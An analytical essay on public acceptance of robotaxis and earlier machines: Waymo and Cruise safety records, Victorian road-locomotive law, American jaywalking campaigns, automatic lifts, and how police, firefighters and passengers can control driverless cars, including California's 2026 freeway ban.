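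Waymo's authorship matters less than it might seem, because the company would have to be hiding more than four in every five of its injury crashes to erase the safety advantage, and the police, insurers and injured people would know about those crashes. Swiss Re, an insurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over an earlier 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. That study was not independent either, but it used a different kind of record.

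### Why opinion has not followed the record

Most people have probably never seen these figures, and those who have may still object for other reasons. A lower crash rate doesn't help a taxi driver who expects to lose his job. It also doesn't show how robotaxi companies handle personal data, which only 17% of Londoners trust them to collect and analyse.

Even objections about safety often concern something that average safety figures leave out. Londoners' most common concern, mentioned by 48%, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies, followed by road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). A car with an excellent average safety record can still behave badly at a police cordon, and California's freeway ban suggests that the worry is fair.

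Drivers may also compare the car with themselves instead of with the average driver. In the poll Huseyin reports, 73% of British drivers would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. Some of them do drive better than average, but the example of the careful driver shows that this is not enough to justify trusting themselves over the car. Control probably matters too. One of Deng and He's interviewees described "a sense of helplessness" at being unable to intervene if something went wrong, and a passenger can feel that even in a perfectly safe car.

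Expecting a car to be safe is different from feeling comfortable in it. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* (November 2026) found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable, yet they tended to believe that the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Some may think that the cars are not that safe yet. To believe otherwise, they would need to accept a company's figures about cars they have never used.

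### Trust in people and trust in systems

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in persons from trust in systems. Trust in a person rests on memories of dealing with them, and it saves us the effort of considering everything they might do. Trust in a system, such as money or medicine, lets us depend on people we will never meet. Someone who puts savings in a bank doesn't need to know the cashier, because she relies on the bank's rules, the regulator and everyone else's acceptance of the currency.

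In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) criticise robotics researchers for modelling trust in robots almost entirely on trust in persons. They think the comparison fails because trust between people is mutual, puts one person under another's judgement and allows each to make moral claims on the other, and none of this holds for a robot. They also borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointing someone and betraying them. A robot can disappoint us by malfunctioning, but it can't betray us because it has no self-interest to pursue at our expense.

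This is partly a dispute about words, since Lee and See's definition of trust doesn't require the trusted agent to trust anyone back. But Wacquez and colleagues make the more practical point that institutions design, build and deploy robots, and that social groups differ in how much they trust those institutions. One could go further and argue that people mostly judge the firm and the regulator rather than the robot.

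#### What Cruise left out

The Cruise case closely fits the distinction between disappointment and betrayal. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the company had not disclosed the dragging at that meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video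 for officials, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not described what it showed. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, citing the cost and the competition.

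The software fault was serious but repairable, and Cruise issued a recall to fix it. The omission was harder to repair because it cast doubt on everything else the company reported. When a regulator learns that a firm described a crash misleadingly, it must not only add the crash to the record but also ask what else is missing, and every earlier safe mile counts for less. Simple models of trust that count successes and failures cannot represent this, because in them the person always sees each outcome correctly.

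Concealment was only one of the causes of Cruise's end. Cruise might have lost its permits over the dragging alone, and General Motors had been losing a great deal of money. Officials and owners also have more power and better information than the public, so their reaction doesn't show how far ordinary people's trust fell. Still, Waymo kept its permits and went on expanding, and support for driverless taxis in San Francisco was much higher in 2025 than just before the crash. Officials and voters seem to have distinguished between firms rather than judging driverless cars only as a type of machine.

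#### What robotaxi users say

Deng and He's interviews give some support to the argument about institutions. One user reasoned that if robotaxis "are allowed to operate on the market", they must have reached a certain level of capability. Another found it reassuring that the authorities had opened testing city by city, with safety staff on board at first. A third was fairly trusting on her first ride because she had heard of no accidents. Even some of the doubts were about the people who programmed the cars. One man wondered whether they held driving licences, and another said that giving a ride a low rating really meant rating whoever wrote the code.

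Yet the same interviewees also judged the car by how it controlled its speed, whether it gave way to pedestrians, whether its screen showed the roadworks ahead and how it might cope with rain. Institutions seem to matter most before the first ride, when people have no other evidence, and the car's behaviour seems to matter more afterwards. A firm's caution can even count against it, as when one user took the suspension of services in extreme weather as a sign that the company preferred to stay in its "comfort zone".

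Interviews with people who chose to ride are a weak test of trust, because anyone who thoroughly distrusted the firm or the government had presumably stayed out of the car. Some of what looks like trust may be resignation. Several users did not mind the cameras because they believed privacy no longer existed, and one pointed out that he could not realistically opt out. Londoners do not yet have to decide whether to ride, so they can be more demanding. As firms take the same cars into countries with different regulators, researchers will be able to compare people's first impressions of nearly the same machine and see how much of the difference depends on their trust in the officials who allowed it.

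## How earlier machines won a place in streets and buildings

People in Britain and the United States have had to adapt to unfamiliar machines before. Steam engines and then cars took over roads that horses and pedestrians had used. Britain put cars in a new legal category, while American motoring groups campaigned to change what people thought streets were for. Lifts once had operators to drive them, and automatic lifts spread mainly because engineers improved them and owners wanted to save on wages.

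### Britain's Locomotive Acts

In Victorian law, a "locomotive" could be an engine that travelled on ordinary roads. The UK's *Locomotive Act 1861* described such engines in its preamble as "likely to become common" and limited them to 10 miles per hour on the open road and 5 in towns. In 1865 Parliament cut these limits to 4 and 2, making the town limit slower than most people walk.

The 1865 rules also required at least three people to work each engine, according to Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help horses past. The crew could not sound the whistle for any purpose, and they had to stop at once if the walker or anyone with a horse raised a hand.

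These rules mostly protected horses, which could bolt at the sight or sound of an engine, and the people riding or driving them. Riders had the right to stop an engine by raising a hand, but pedestrians without horses did not. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that riders still had this right in 1883.

Montgomery explains in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths* that an English motorist in 1895 needed someone to walk ahead of the car, but that person did not have to carry a flag. The 1865 flag rule covered every locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", which would include a petrol or electric car. But in 1878, before cars arrived, the UK Parliament replaced the rule for England with one that required somebody to walk at least 20 yards ahead and did not mention a flag. Accounts disagree about whether the flag rule applied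 to cars, with some describing it as a rule for heavy traction engines and others saying that motorists had to send someone ahead with a flag until 1896.

Even the ministers who freed cars from these rules got them wrong. According to Hansard, Henry Chaplin told the House of Commons in June 1896 that a man still had to walk 20 yards ahead waving a red flag, while Lord Harris had told the House of Lords two months earlier that the distance was 40 yards. According to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), local authorities could insist on a flag after 1878, and Henry Hewetson, an agent for Benz engines, enraged the police by mocking the rule, sending his small son ahead with a scrap of red ribbon on a pencil. The paragraph that Parliament passed in 1878 gives local authorities no such power, so either the power came from somewhere else or the story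 was embellished as it was retold.

The requirement that someone walk in front was a real obstacle. Harris said the courts had applied the law to any vehicle not moved by a man's legs or a horse, even a motor tricycle. In January 1896 a constable in Kent chased and stopped a Benz that had passed his cottage at about eight miles per hour with nobody walking in front. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) puts the fines and costs for its driver, a Mr Arnold, at more than £4. Arnold argued that the Acts did not cover his car. A Scottish motor pioneer named Johnston made the same argument about his own, but Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* reports that a judge convicted Johnston anyway.

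#### Whether the law held back British cars

Chaplin told the Commons that England was "greatly behind" other countries and that foreigners held the chief patents. Autocar estimates that there were perhaps six cars in the country in 1895. Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, argues that the Acts markedly reduced the incentive to invent, because a firm has little reason to develop a machine that its customers can't use.

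But the Acts can explain only a short delay to cars. According to *The growth of motor traffic* in Traffic in Towns, the first car to run on British roads was a Benz imported in 1888, only eight years before the law changed, and nearly 400,000 motor vehicles were in use by 1914. Foreman-Peck counts 334 British firms that entered car-making between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France and 94 in Germany, where the authorities thought the railways were good enough. The count is crude because many of the firms probably made very few cars, but it does not suggest that the Acts did lasting harm. British engineers also had less reason to work on petrol engines because they had cheap coal and efficient steam engines.

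The Acts may have done more damage earlier, to light steam vehicles. Lord Clifden told the Lords in 1896 that he had seen "a good many experiments" with light road engines thirty or forty years before, and had once ridden in one. A limit of 4 miles per hour removed most of the reason to continue these experiments, though nobody can know whether they would have produced a practical vehicle. The limit affected heavy, slow engines less, and Foreman-Peck estimates that perhaps 8,000 of them were hauling threshing machines along British roads in the 1890s.

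#### How cars became carriages

The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* left the old rules in force for heavy engines, though people usually describe it as a repeal. It exempted vehicles that weighed under three tons and emitted no visible smoke, let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour, and classed them as carriages. Montgomery adds that the Local Government Board then cut the limit to 12 miles per hour. The Irish board kept the higher limit, perhaps because its head was a keen motorist.

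Much of the opposition in the Commons concerned livelihoods and the cost of repairing roads. One MP had overheard his cab driver asking a policeman not to let him vote "for those blessed autos". Another feared for Irish horse breeders. Several asked who would pay when heavy vehicles cut up country lanes. Supporters replied that the country was losing an industry to its rivals, but they also admitted how little they knew. Harris said that the government was "legislating somewhat in the dark", and another former minister asked for regulations that could change as the machines did.

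Parliament gave the car a place on the road by classifying it as a carriage. Existing laws and customs for carriages, on matters such as lights and dangerous driving, then applied to cars too. Some American states have similarly classified delivery robots as pedestrians. Reusing rules is quicker than waiting for new norms to form, but the old rules may fit badly. For example, police had judged "furious driving" partly by how hard the horse was working, which they couldn't do with a car.

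### Joy riders and jaywalkers

In American cities, people argued about whether pedestrians still belonged in the roadway. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) reports that most city people in the 1910s saw the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Pedestrians crossed where they liked, vendors pushed carts and children played. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists".

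Cars made this arrangement deadly. Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. The public mostly blamed the cars. Safety parades included floats that depicted cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children killed in the streets.

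Many people wanted to limit how fast cars could go. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. In a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured governors and 161 opposed them. Speed was one of the car's main advantages over horses and streetcars, so the local motor trade paid for a large campaign against the Cincinnati plan. Voters rejected it by about seven to one, according to a newspaper headline the next day.

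Norton thinks this scare, more than anything else, taught the industry that it had to change people's idea of what streets were for. He disagrees with historians such as Scott Bottles, who holds that the public chose the car. The Cincinnati vote gives Bottles some support. The industry's money may have swayed many voters, but such a heavy defeat suggests that others already wanted fast cars.

#### How "jaywalker" spread

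Pedestrians called reckless motorists "joy riders". Motorists replied with "jaywalker", from "jay", slang for an unsophisticated person from the country. In a 1911 Kansas City cartoon, the jaywalkers were pedestrians who got in the way of other pedestrians. By 1913 the word more often meant people who wandered across the street without regard for traffic. When New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, *The New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

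Motor clubs and safety reformers made the word "jaywalker" familiar by embarrassing people in public. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. San Francisco pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms in 1920. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. One couple collected about 15 cards by deliberately crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. A New York parade featured a slow Model T Ford that repeatedly hit a clown from behind.

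Car manufacturers also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. From 1924 their trade association, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, gave reporters accident forms to fill in, collected them and sent back its own conclusions about who was to blame. George Graham, the manufacturer who proposed the scheme, announced before any forms had come back that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70% to 90% of all accidents, and he suspected a "smoke screen".

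Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 uses of "jaywalker" and related words in 1924 alone, compared with 119 articles containing them in all the years up to 1922. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion, but safety campaigns were also spreading the word in those years, so the count can't show how much of the increase came from the association's news service.

Pedestrians had their own insult for motorists, "jay driver", but it never caught on. Norton gives two reasons. No organisation as powerful as the motor industry promoted the term, and "jay" meant a simpleton, which was not how people thought of someone in charge of a fast, modern car. "Clanker", the insult for robots, also has no such organisation promoting it, though it can spread online.

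#### Los Angeles

Rules alone had done little to keep people out of the roadway. A safety expert from Kansas City reported that women there had used their parasols to hit policemen who tried to enforce the rules. Los Angeles got better results by preparing the public first. In 1922 its motoring groups formed a traffic commission with the electric railways, led by the top regional salesman for the carmaker Studebaker. The commission hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, who wrote an ordinance requiring downtown pedestrians to cross at crosswalks and obey signals.

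The ordinance took effect in January 1925. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcing it, and arranged for every radio station to broadcast talks on the new rules each night for a week. The police then blew whistles at jaywalkers instead of fining them. Most offenders "grinned sheepishly and scuttled back to the curb", where an amused crowd was watching. After some months, the police began making more arrests. A Chicago reporter who visited the following winter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals.

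Bicchieri's two expectations help explain why whistles worked better than earlier rules. People already had reason to expect others to keep out of traffic's way, because anyone who didn't might die. The whistle added the expectation of disapproval. Offenders learned that others found them ridiculous, and onlookers learned what would happen if they did the same. Once many people saw jaywalking as foolish, the city could punish it more easily.

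In return, McClintock's ordinance let pedestrians stop oncoming cars by raising a hand where there was no signal, much as British riders had been able to stop a steam engine. But the *Los Angeles Times* noted that no pedestrian believed the cars would stop, so nobody used the right. Raising a hand had been much less risky for a rider in 1865, because the engine moved at walking pace and had a crew of three.

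Motoring groups promoted the Los Angeles code to other cities. In Washington, M. O. Eldridge, an executive of the American Automobile Association, became traffic director in 1925, and his police arrested 83 pedestrians that December. The judge found the 45 who came to court guilty but let them go once they joined a "Careful Walkers' Club". Eldridge's deputy had objected to the approach, saying that their job was to protect people using the streets, "not humiliate them".

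By 1930, according to Norton, most Americans agreed that busy streets were for vehicles except at crosswalks. Many still crossed wherever they thought it was safe. People's views about what they ought to do had therefore changed more than their behavior.

#### Streetcars before cars

One criticism of Norton's account is that it understates earlier conflicts over streetcars. Electric streetcars had been killing pedestrians since the 1890s, and Brooklyn's baseball team, the Dodgers, was named after the residents who had to dodge them. Well before most city people saw a car, they had therefore met fast, heavy machines in the street and argued about who should get out of the way. Norton acknowledges that the balance between street users was "always delicate", but he writes mainly about motorists and pedestrians.

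This criticism weakens the impression that motorists overturned a peaceful custom. It weakens the rest of Norton's argument less, because streetcars stayed on their rails. Pedestrians could avoid them by keeping off the track, and children could play elsewhere in the street. Cars could go anywhere in the roadway, so they threatened every other use of it.

### Lifts without operators

Early lifts needed an operator to drive the car, stop it level with the floor and work the doors. By about 1900 manufacturers could also supply lifts that passengers operated themselves. Henn's radio report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* gives the popular version of what happened next. People stepped into these lifts, saw no operator and walked straight out. In 1945 a strike by New York's operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded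 a change. The industry won passengers over with advertisements showing children and grandmothers in the lifts, a soothing recorded voice, a telephone and a big red stop button.

Henn reports that Google's designers were studying the lessons of automatic lifts while they worked on the self-driving car project that later became Waymo. They did not want to repeat the wait of more than 50 years before the lifts were everywhere.

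#### Why it took so long

Fear only partly explains the wait. Gray shows in *The History of Operatorless Elevators* that early automatic lifts could not have coped with a busy building. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the lift answered only one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait until it was free. This was tolerable in a small block of flats but would not have worked in an office tower during the morning rush. Some owners bought lifts that operators ran during rush hours and passengers ran at quieter times.

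In 1925 engineers at the manufacturer Otis completed a system that registered several calls and collected all the passengers going the same way. Otis advertised its push-button lifts as "safer and surer than human hands and heads", but it still offered a version with an operator for busy buildings, in which the doors opened by themselves and the operator closed them. The version without an operator had no powered doors. Gray thinks this may have been because the doors of the time were not safe enough to leave unattended.

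Owners already had a reason to get rid of lift operators. An Otis representative calculated in 1927 that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. A trade magazine added that the automatic lift "never loafs in the hallways". Owners of large buildings would have switched in the 1920s if wages had been the only consideration, so they must have been waiting for better machines, calmer passengers or both.

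#### Testing the story of the strike

If the 1945 strike turned opinion, automatic lifts should have spread soon afterwards, and fastest in New York. The evidence is scattered, but it does not fit this well. Realtime 1960s retells a news story from 1963 in which a union president said that New York had had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and now had 10,000. So the city still employed tens of thousands of operators five years after the strike, and then lost about 9% of them a year. (Without a figure for 1945, it is impossible to tell whether the decline had already begun by 1950.)

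Other cities seem to have moved at least as quickly. In a 1953 report reproduced by Pessimists Archive, a Chicago union campaigned against automatic lifts, and manufacturers said Chicago led the nation in installing them in office buildings. The Health Care Blog dates automatic doors to 1948 and the "first operatorless elevator" to 1950, in Dallas. Gray's history shows that the Dallas lift was not the first, but it may have been among the first to run without an operator in a large office building.

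New York had also had lift strikes before. One in 1936 lasted for weeks, according to Elevator World's *A Tin Hat at the Elevator Historical Society*. Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943) describes thousands of office workers climbing the stairs of Radio City, where 27,000 people worked. Neither strike ended the use of operators. This may be because owners had little money for new lifts during the Depression and little chance of getting them during the war, as a defender of the popular account could argue. But if so, the return of peacetime building explains much of the timing.

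Some details also look exaggerated. Henn says the 1945 strike cost $100 million in lost taxes, or about $67 for each of the 1.5 million workers. A typical factory worker then earned less than that in a week. The Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported on the fifth day that both sides had accepted arbitration and that the mayor put the cost to employers and workers in the millions of dollars. Parziale (2021), a labour historian, studies the strike for what it shows about solidarity between groups of workers, rather than as a turning point for automation.

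The strike probably gave building owners another reason to automate, since lifts without operators would keep running during a strike. It may have done less to change passengers' minds, because being annoyed by a strike does not obviously make office workers trust a machine.

#### Buttons, voices and telephones

The recorded voice and the telephone may help explain the change, but buttons can't, because lifts had had them since the 1890s. The voice and the telephone replaced some of what an operator had provided. According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, owners kept operators on partly because they gave riders a sense of security. A telephone let riders call for help if the lift got stuck, and the stop button gave them some control. These features probably reassured people, but there seems to be no study comparing lifts with and without them.

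Better machines and savings on wages therefore explain the spread of lifts without operators more than the strike or the soothing voice does. Owners of busy buildings could save operators' wages only after engineers had made lifts that could serve a crowd and close their own doors safely. Passengers then had a practical reason to get used to these lifts, because they would otherwise have had to take the stairs.

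People's fears also changed once automatic lifts were common. The 1963 story describes young women who refused to enter an empty lift and waited until perhaps half a dozen people had got in. They seem to have been afraid of being alone with a stranger without an operator to help. Some newer buildings were installing television cameras. A private robotaxi removes a stranger, the driver, from the car, but shared driverless vehicles could again leave a passenger alone with a stranger.

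### How far the comparison with robots goes

The table sets these cases beside the robots now in public places.

| | Cars in Britain | Cars in American cities | Lifts without operators | Robots today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Open roads | Open streets | A closed shaft | Streets, pavements and buildings |
| Who bore the risk | Other road users, including people with horses | Mostly pedestrians | Passengers | Passengers and bystanders |
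| Who organised for the machine | Would-be makers and users | Motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers | Lift manufacturers and building owners | The firms that build and run robots |
| Who resisted | Cab drivers and some MPs | Pedestrians, parents and many judges | Operators' unions and wary passengers | Some workers, residents and disabled people |
| How long it took | 8 years from the first car to the exemption | About 20 years | More than 50 years | Unfinished |

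The lift comparison suits a robotaxi firm because it is about customers. People who get into a robotaxi, like people who get into an automatic lift, have chosen to do so, and a calm voice and a way to call for help may reassure them. But nobody in the street has to give way to a lift, so the history of lifts is of very little use to Ackerman, who was stuck in the road because a delivery robot was standing on the ramp.

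Bystanders' experience is closer to that of American pedestrians in the 1920s, who also had to deal with a machine that others had brought into a shared space. Motorists could force people off the street because a car might hit them, and ridicule of jaywalkers built on that fear. Robots, however, brake for people, and a delivery robot weighs far less than a car. If pedestrians learn to exploit this braking, a new campaign against jaywalking would have to persuade them to stay out of the way of machines they don't much fear.

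Motorists also became numerous. A pedestrian in 1925 might own a car, or hope to, and so could benefit from the new rules. Most people who step around a delivery robot will never own one, although some will have food delivered by one. Robot firms therefore can't count on millions of owners to pressure people to keep out of the way. But a few firms can agree on a message, or on a change to how their robots behave, far more easily than millions of drivers could.

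The accident forms of 1924 are a reason to ask who compiles today's figures, because Graham knew what his statistics would show before he had any. Waymo also publishes its own safety comparisons, but outsiders can check them against police records and insurance claims, and its cars record what happened in a crash. Arguments over blame should be easier to settle than they were in Cobb's courtroom if officials and injured people can see the recordings.

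We can't use these cases to predict how long people will take to accept robots, partly because the answer depends on where one starts counting. Britain took 31 years to relax the rules of 1865 for cars, but only eight if one counts from the arrival of the first car. Automatic lifts took half a century to win acceptance if one counts from 1900, and much less if one counts from the arrival of automatic doors. The machines also changed over that time. The lift that New Yorkers were accepting in 1963 was much better than the one their grandparents had walked out of.

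A more serious problem is that all of these machines succeeded. Many others failed, and looking only at the successes makes resistance seem like a delay before inevitable acceptance. Foreman-Peck mentions a steam omnibus that a Mr Hancock ran between the City of London and Paddington in 1833. The service stopped after a few months, so Londoners who disliked it never had to get used to it.

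## Who may command, stop or take over a machine

Victorian riders could stop a steam engine by signalling to its crew with a raised hand. A driverless car has no crew on board, so anyone who wants to stop or move it has to use its software, go through a remote operator or get in its way.

### Ways of dividing control

Engineers distinguish several ways for a person and a machine to divide control. Under supervisory control, a person sets a goal, the machine does the moment-to-moment work, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. The idea comes from work on undersea robots, lunar vehicles and other machines that were too far away to steer directly. Under shared control, both act on the same task at once, as when a lane-keeping system turns the steering wheel slightly while the driver is holding it. Under traded control, they take turns. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans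 and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of two airline pilots. One announces "I take control" and the other answers "You have it", so both know who is flying.

A level of automation describes how much of the control the machine has. Flemisch and colleagues use a continuous scale from manual to fully automated. The car industry uses six levels, numbered 0 to 5, defined by the engineering body SAE International. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, nobody on board has to take over while the car stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.

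These levels describe who drives but not who may give orders. On a single robotaxi trip, a passenger chooses the destination, the software drives, a remote operator may give advice, and an employee may come out and drive the car away if it gets stuck.

### When responsibility and ability don't match

Flemisch and colleagues propose a test for any such arrangement. Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out, which includes having enough time. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do. Control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility is a duty that somebody assigns in advance and that others use afterwards to decide who is to blame. Earlier researchers had argued that authority and responsibility should match, and Flemisch and colleagues add ability:

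responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for something they aren't allowed to control, or be given authority over a task they can't perform. A small child can't judge traffic, for example, so the parent decides when to cross the road and takes the blame if something goes wrong.

A driver can have the authority and responsibility to brake without being able to do so in time. For example, a level 3 car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about motorway speed, while its driver reads. The maker allows this, but she is responsible for the car as soon as it signals her to take over. The signal comes 120 metres before a stationary lorry. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop, so she has to start braking within 56 metres, or less than two seconds. If she needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation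 and reach the pedal, the car hits the lorry before she touches the brake.

The maker could fix this by having the car warn her at least 214 metres ahead or brake by itself, or by accepting responsibility for the crash. Telling her in the manual to stay alert would not give her more time.

The test is harder to apply in the street. Flemisch and colleagues assume that a system's designers usually decide in advance who has authority over it, but a police officer's authority comes from the state, and she may never have dealt with the machine before. The machine's engineers decide which of her signals it can recognise, so she can have full legal authority over a car but be unable to exercise it.

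### Who can make a robotaxi do what

The table shows what different people can make a robotaxi do in California in late 2026.

| Person | What they can make it do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Go to a chosen place, or pull over where the software finds room | Cannot steer or brake |
| Owner, usually the firm that runs it | Stay off certain roads, or run new software | Changes mostly apply to the whole fleet |
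| Remote operator | Stop, take another route, or move as an official directs | Needs a working data link |
| Police officer | Stop, move or leave an area, by way of the firm or by taking manual control | The car may not understand signals or shouts |
| Firefighter | The same as a police officer | The same, and cannot issue a notice of a traffic violation |
| Road worker | Keep out of a closed lane, if the software recognises the cones, signs or hand signals | The emergency law does not name road workers among the officials it covers |
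| Bystander | Stop, by standing in front of it | Cannot make it leave |

Almost anyone can stop a robotaxi, but few people can make it go somewhere else. That is enough for a pedestrian at a crossing, who only needs the car to stop, but a fire crew whose engine is blocked by a stopped car needs it to move.

Passengers have very little power over a self-driving car. The California DMV regulation *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, who may summon it or enter a destination. Even owners would have to share control with the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* bars a manufacturer from letting a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has the latest approved software.

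### The freeway ban of November 2026

ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports Elliot Slade's account of a Waymo ride on Highway 101 in May 2026. When the car reached some roadworks, it first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The robotaxi then took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade said he and his fiancé had feared for their lives.

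Records show seven cases on Bay Area roads on one day that month. Waymo restricted its freeway trips, and in June it recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the recall followed several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into work sites.

The problem came back after freeway trips resumed. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 so that crews could clear debris, a routine manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video of what followed, which drew more than 3.3 million views. A Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars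 and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting in line.

The officers eventually controlled the car by blocking its path, which any bystander could have done. The highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers in them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesman as saying the traffic break also contributed to the decision. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction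 zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before they may return.

The order covers only California, but Waymo also paused freeway trips everywhere else, while trips on ordinary streets continued. It had offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted freeway rides in California once before in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

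Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that the encounters with construction zones caused no injuries or collisions. This is a weak argument against the order because the department did not have to wait for someone to get hurt. The regulations define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. Some road workers have little more than a line of cones between them and the traffic. Three cars also entered the same closure, which suggests a fault in the software they share and is a reason to restrict the whole fleet. If a human driver made the same mistake, normally only that driver would lose their licence.

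The ban may also create risks, though. Some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now ride with a human driver, and human drivers crash more often on average. Others will take a robotaxi through city streets, where there are more pedestrians. Without separate crash figures for freeways, it is hard to say whether these risks outweigh the danger to road workers.

### Why cars struggle with gestures and improvised orders

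A human driver who comes to a traffic break knows not to drive through the gap beside the patrol car, but a robotaxi's software usually treats a gap beside stopped vehicles as a place to drive. Waymo had also made its cars more likely to go round obstacles such as double-parked vans, which is similar to going round a line of stopped cars. It is unclear whether that change affected what happened on Interstate 280.

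To follow an officer's wave, a driverless car's software has to detect the arm and determine whether the person has authority and whether the wave is for this car or the one behind it. It also has to interpret the gesture, since a raised palm can mean "stop" or "thank you". Then it may have to break an ordinary rule, because officers sometimes direct traffic through red lights or onto the wrong side of the road. An improvised order such as "Back up and go round by the church" is harder still, because the software has to recognise the speech, identify which building the officer means and infer that she wants the street clear.

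Self-driving cars can already follow some hand signals. In 2019 Waymo released video of one of its cars following an officer's signals at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had failed. But problems with people directing traffic by hand were among the reasons for one of its recalls in November 2026.

Firms also have to decide whose signals a self-driving car should obey. A thief can send the car down an alley if it obeys anyone in a high-visibility jacket, but a car that obeys only uniformed police will ignore a passer-by who runs into the road to warn traffic about a crash. A human driver can check by looking for the wreck or asking the passer-by. One compromise would be for the car to slow down or stop for almost anyone, but to require stronger evidence before following a signal to break a traffic rule. Stopping can still cause problems, for example if the car stops on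 top of a fire hose.

Digital messages could replace some gestures. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told a reporter that transport agencies already feed information about roadworks into data exchanges that connect to vehicles. This should help with planned closures, but less with a traffic break that an officer starts because a ladder has just fallen off a lorry.

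### Fire crews, police notices and exclusion zones

In January 2023 a driverless Cruise car approached the hoses at a fire in San Francisco, and firefighters smashed a window to make it stop. By August the city's fire department had recorded about 55 incidents that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The count relied on crews' reports, so it may have missed some minor delays.

Such clashes continued as the fleets grew. ABC News reported that a Waymo carried a passenger into an apparent police standoff in Los Angeles. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, warned robotaxi firms to keep their cars from blocking emergency crews. The agency wanted changes by the end of the month, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

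Californian police also had trouble ticketing driverless cars for traffic violations, because the usual ticket goes to a driver. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had nobody to give a ticket to. Since 1 July 2026 officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the firm. *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, requires the notice to include at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate.

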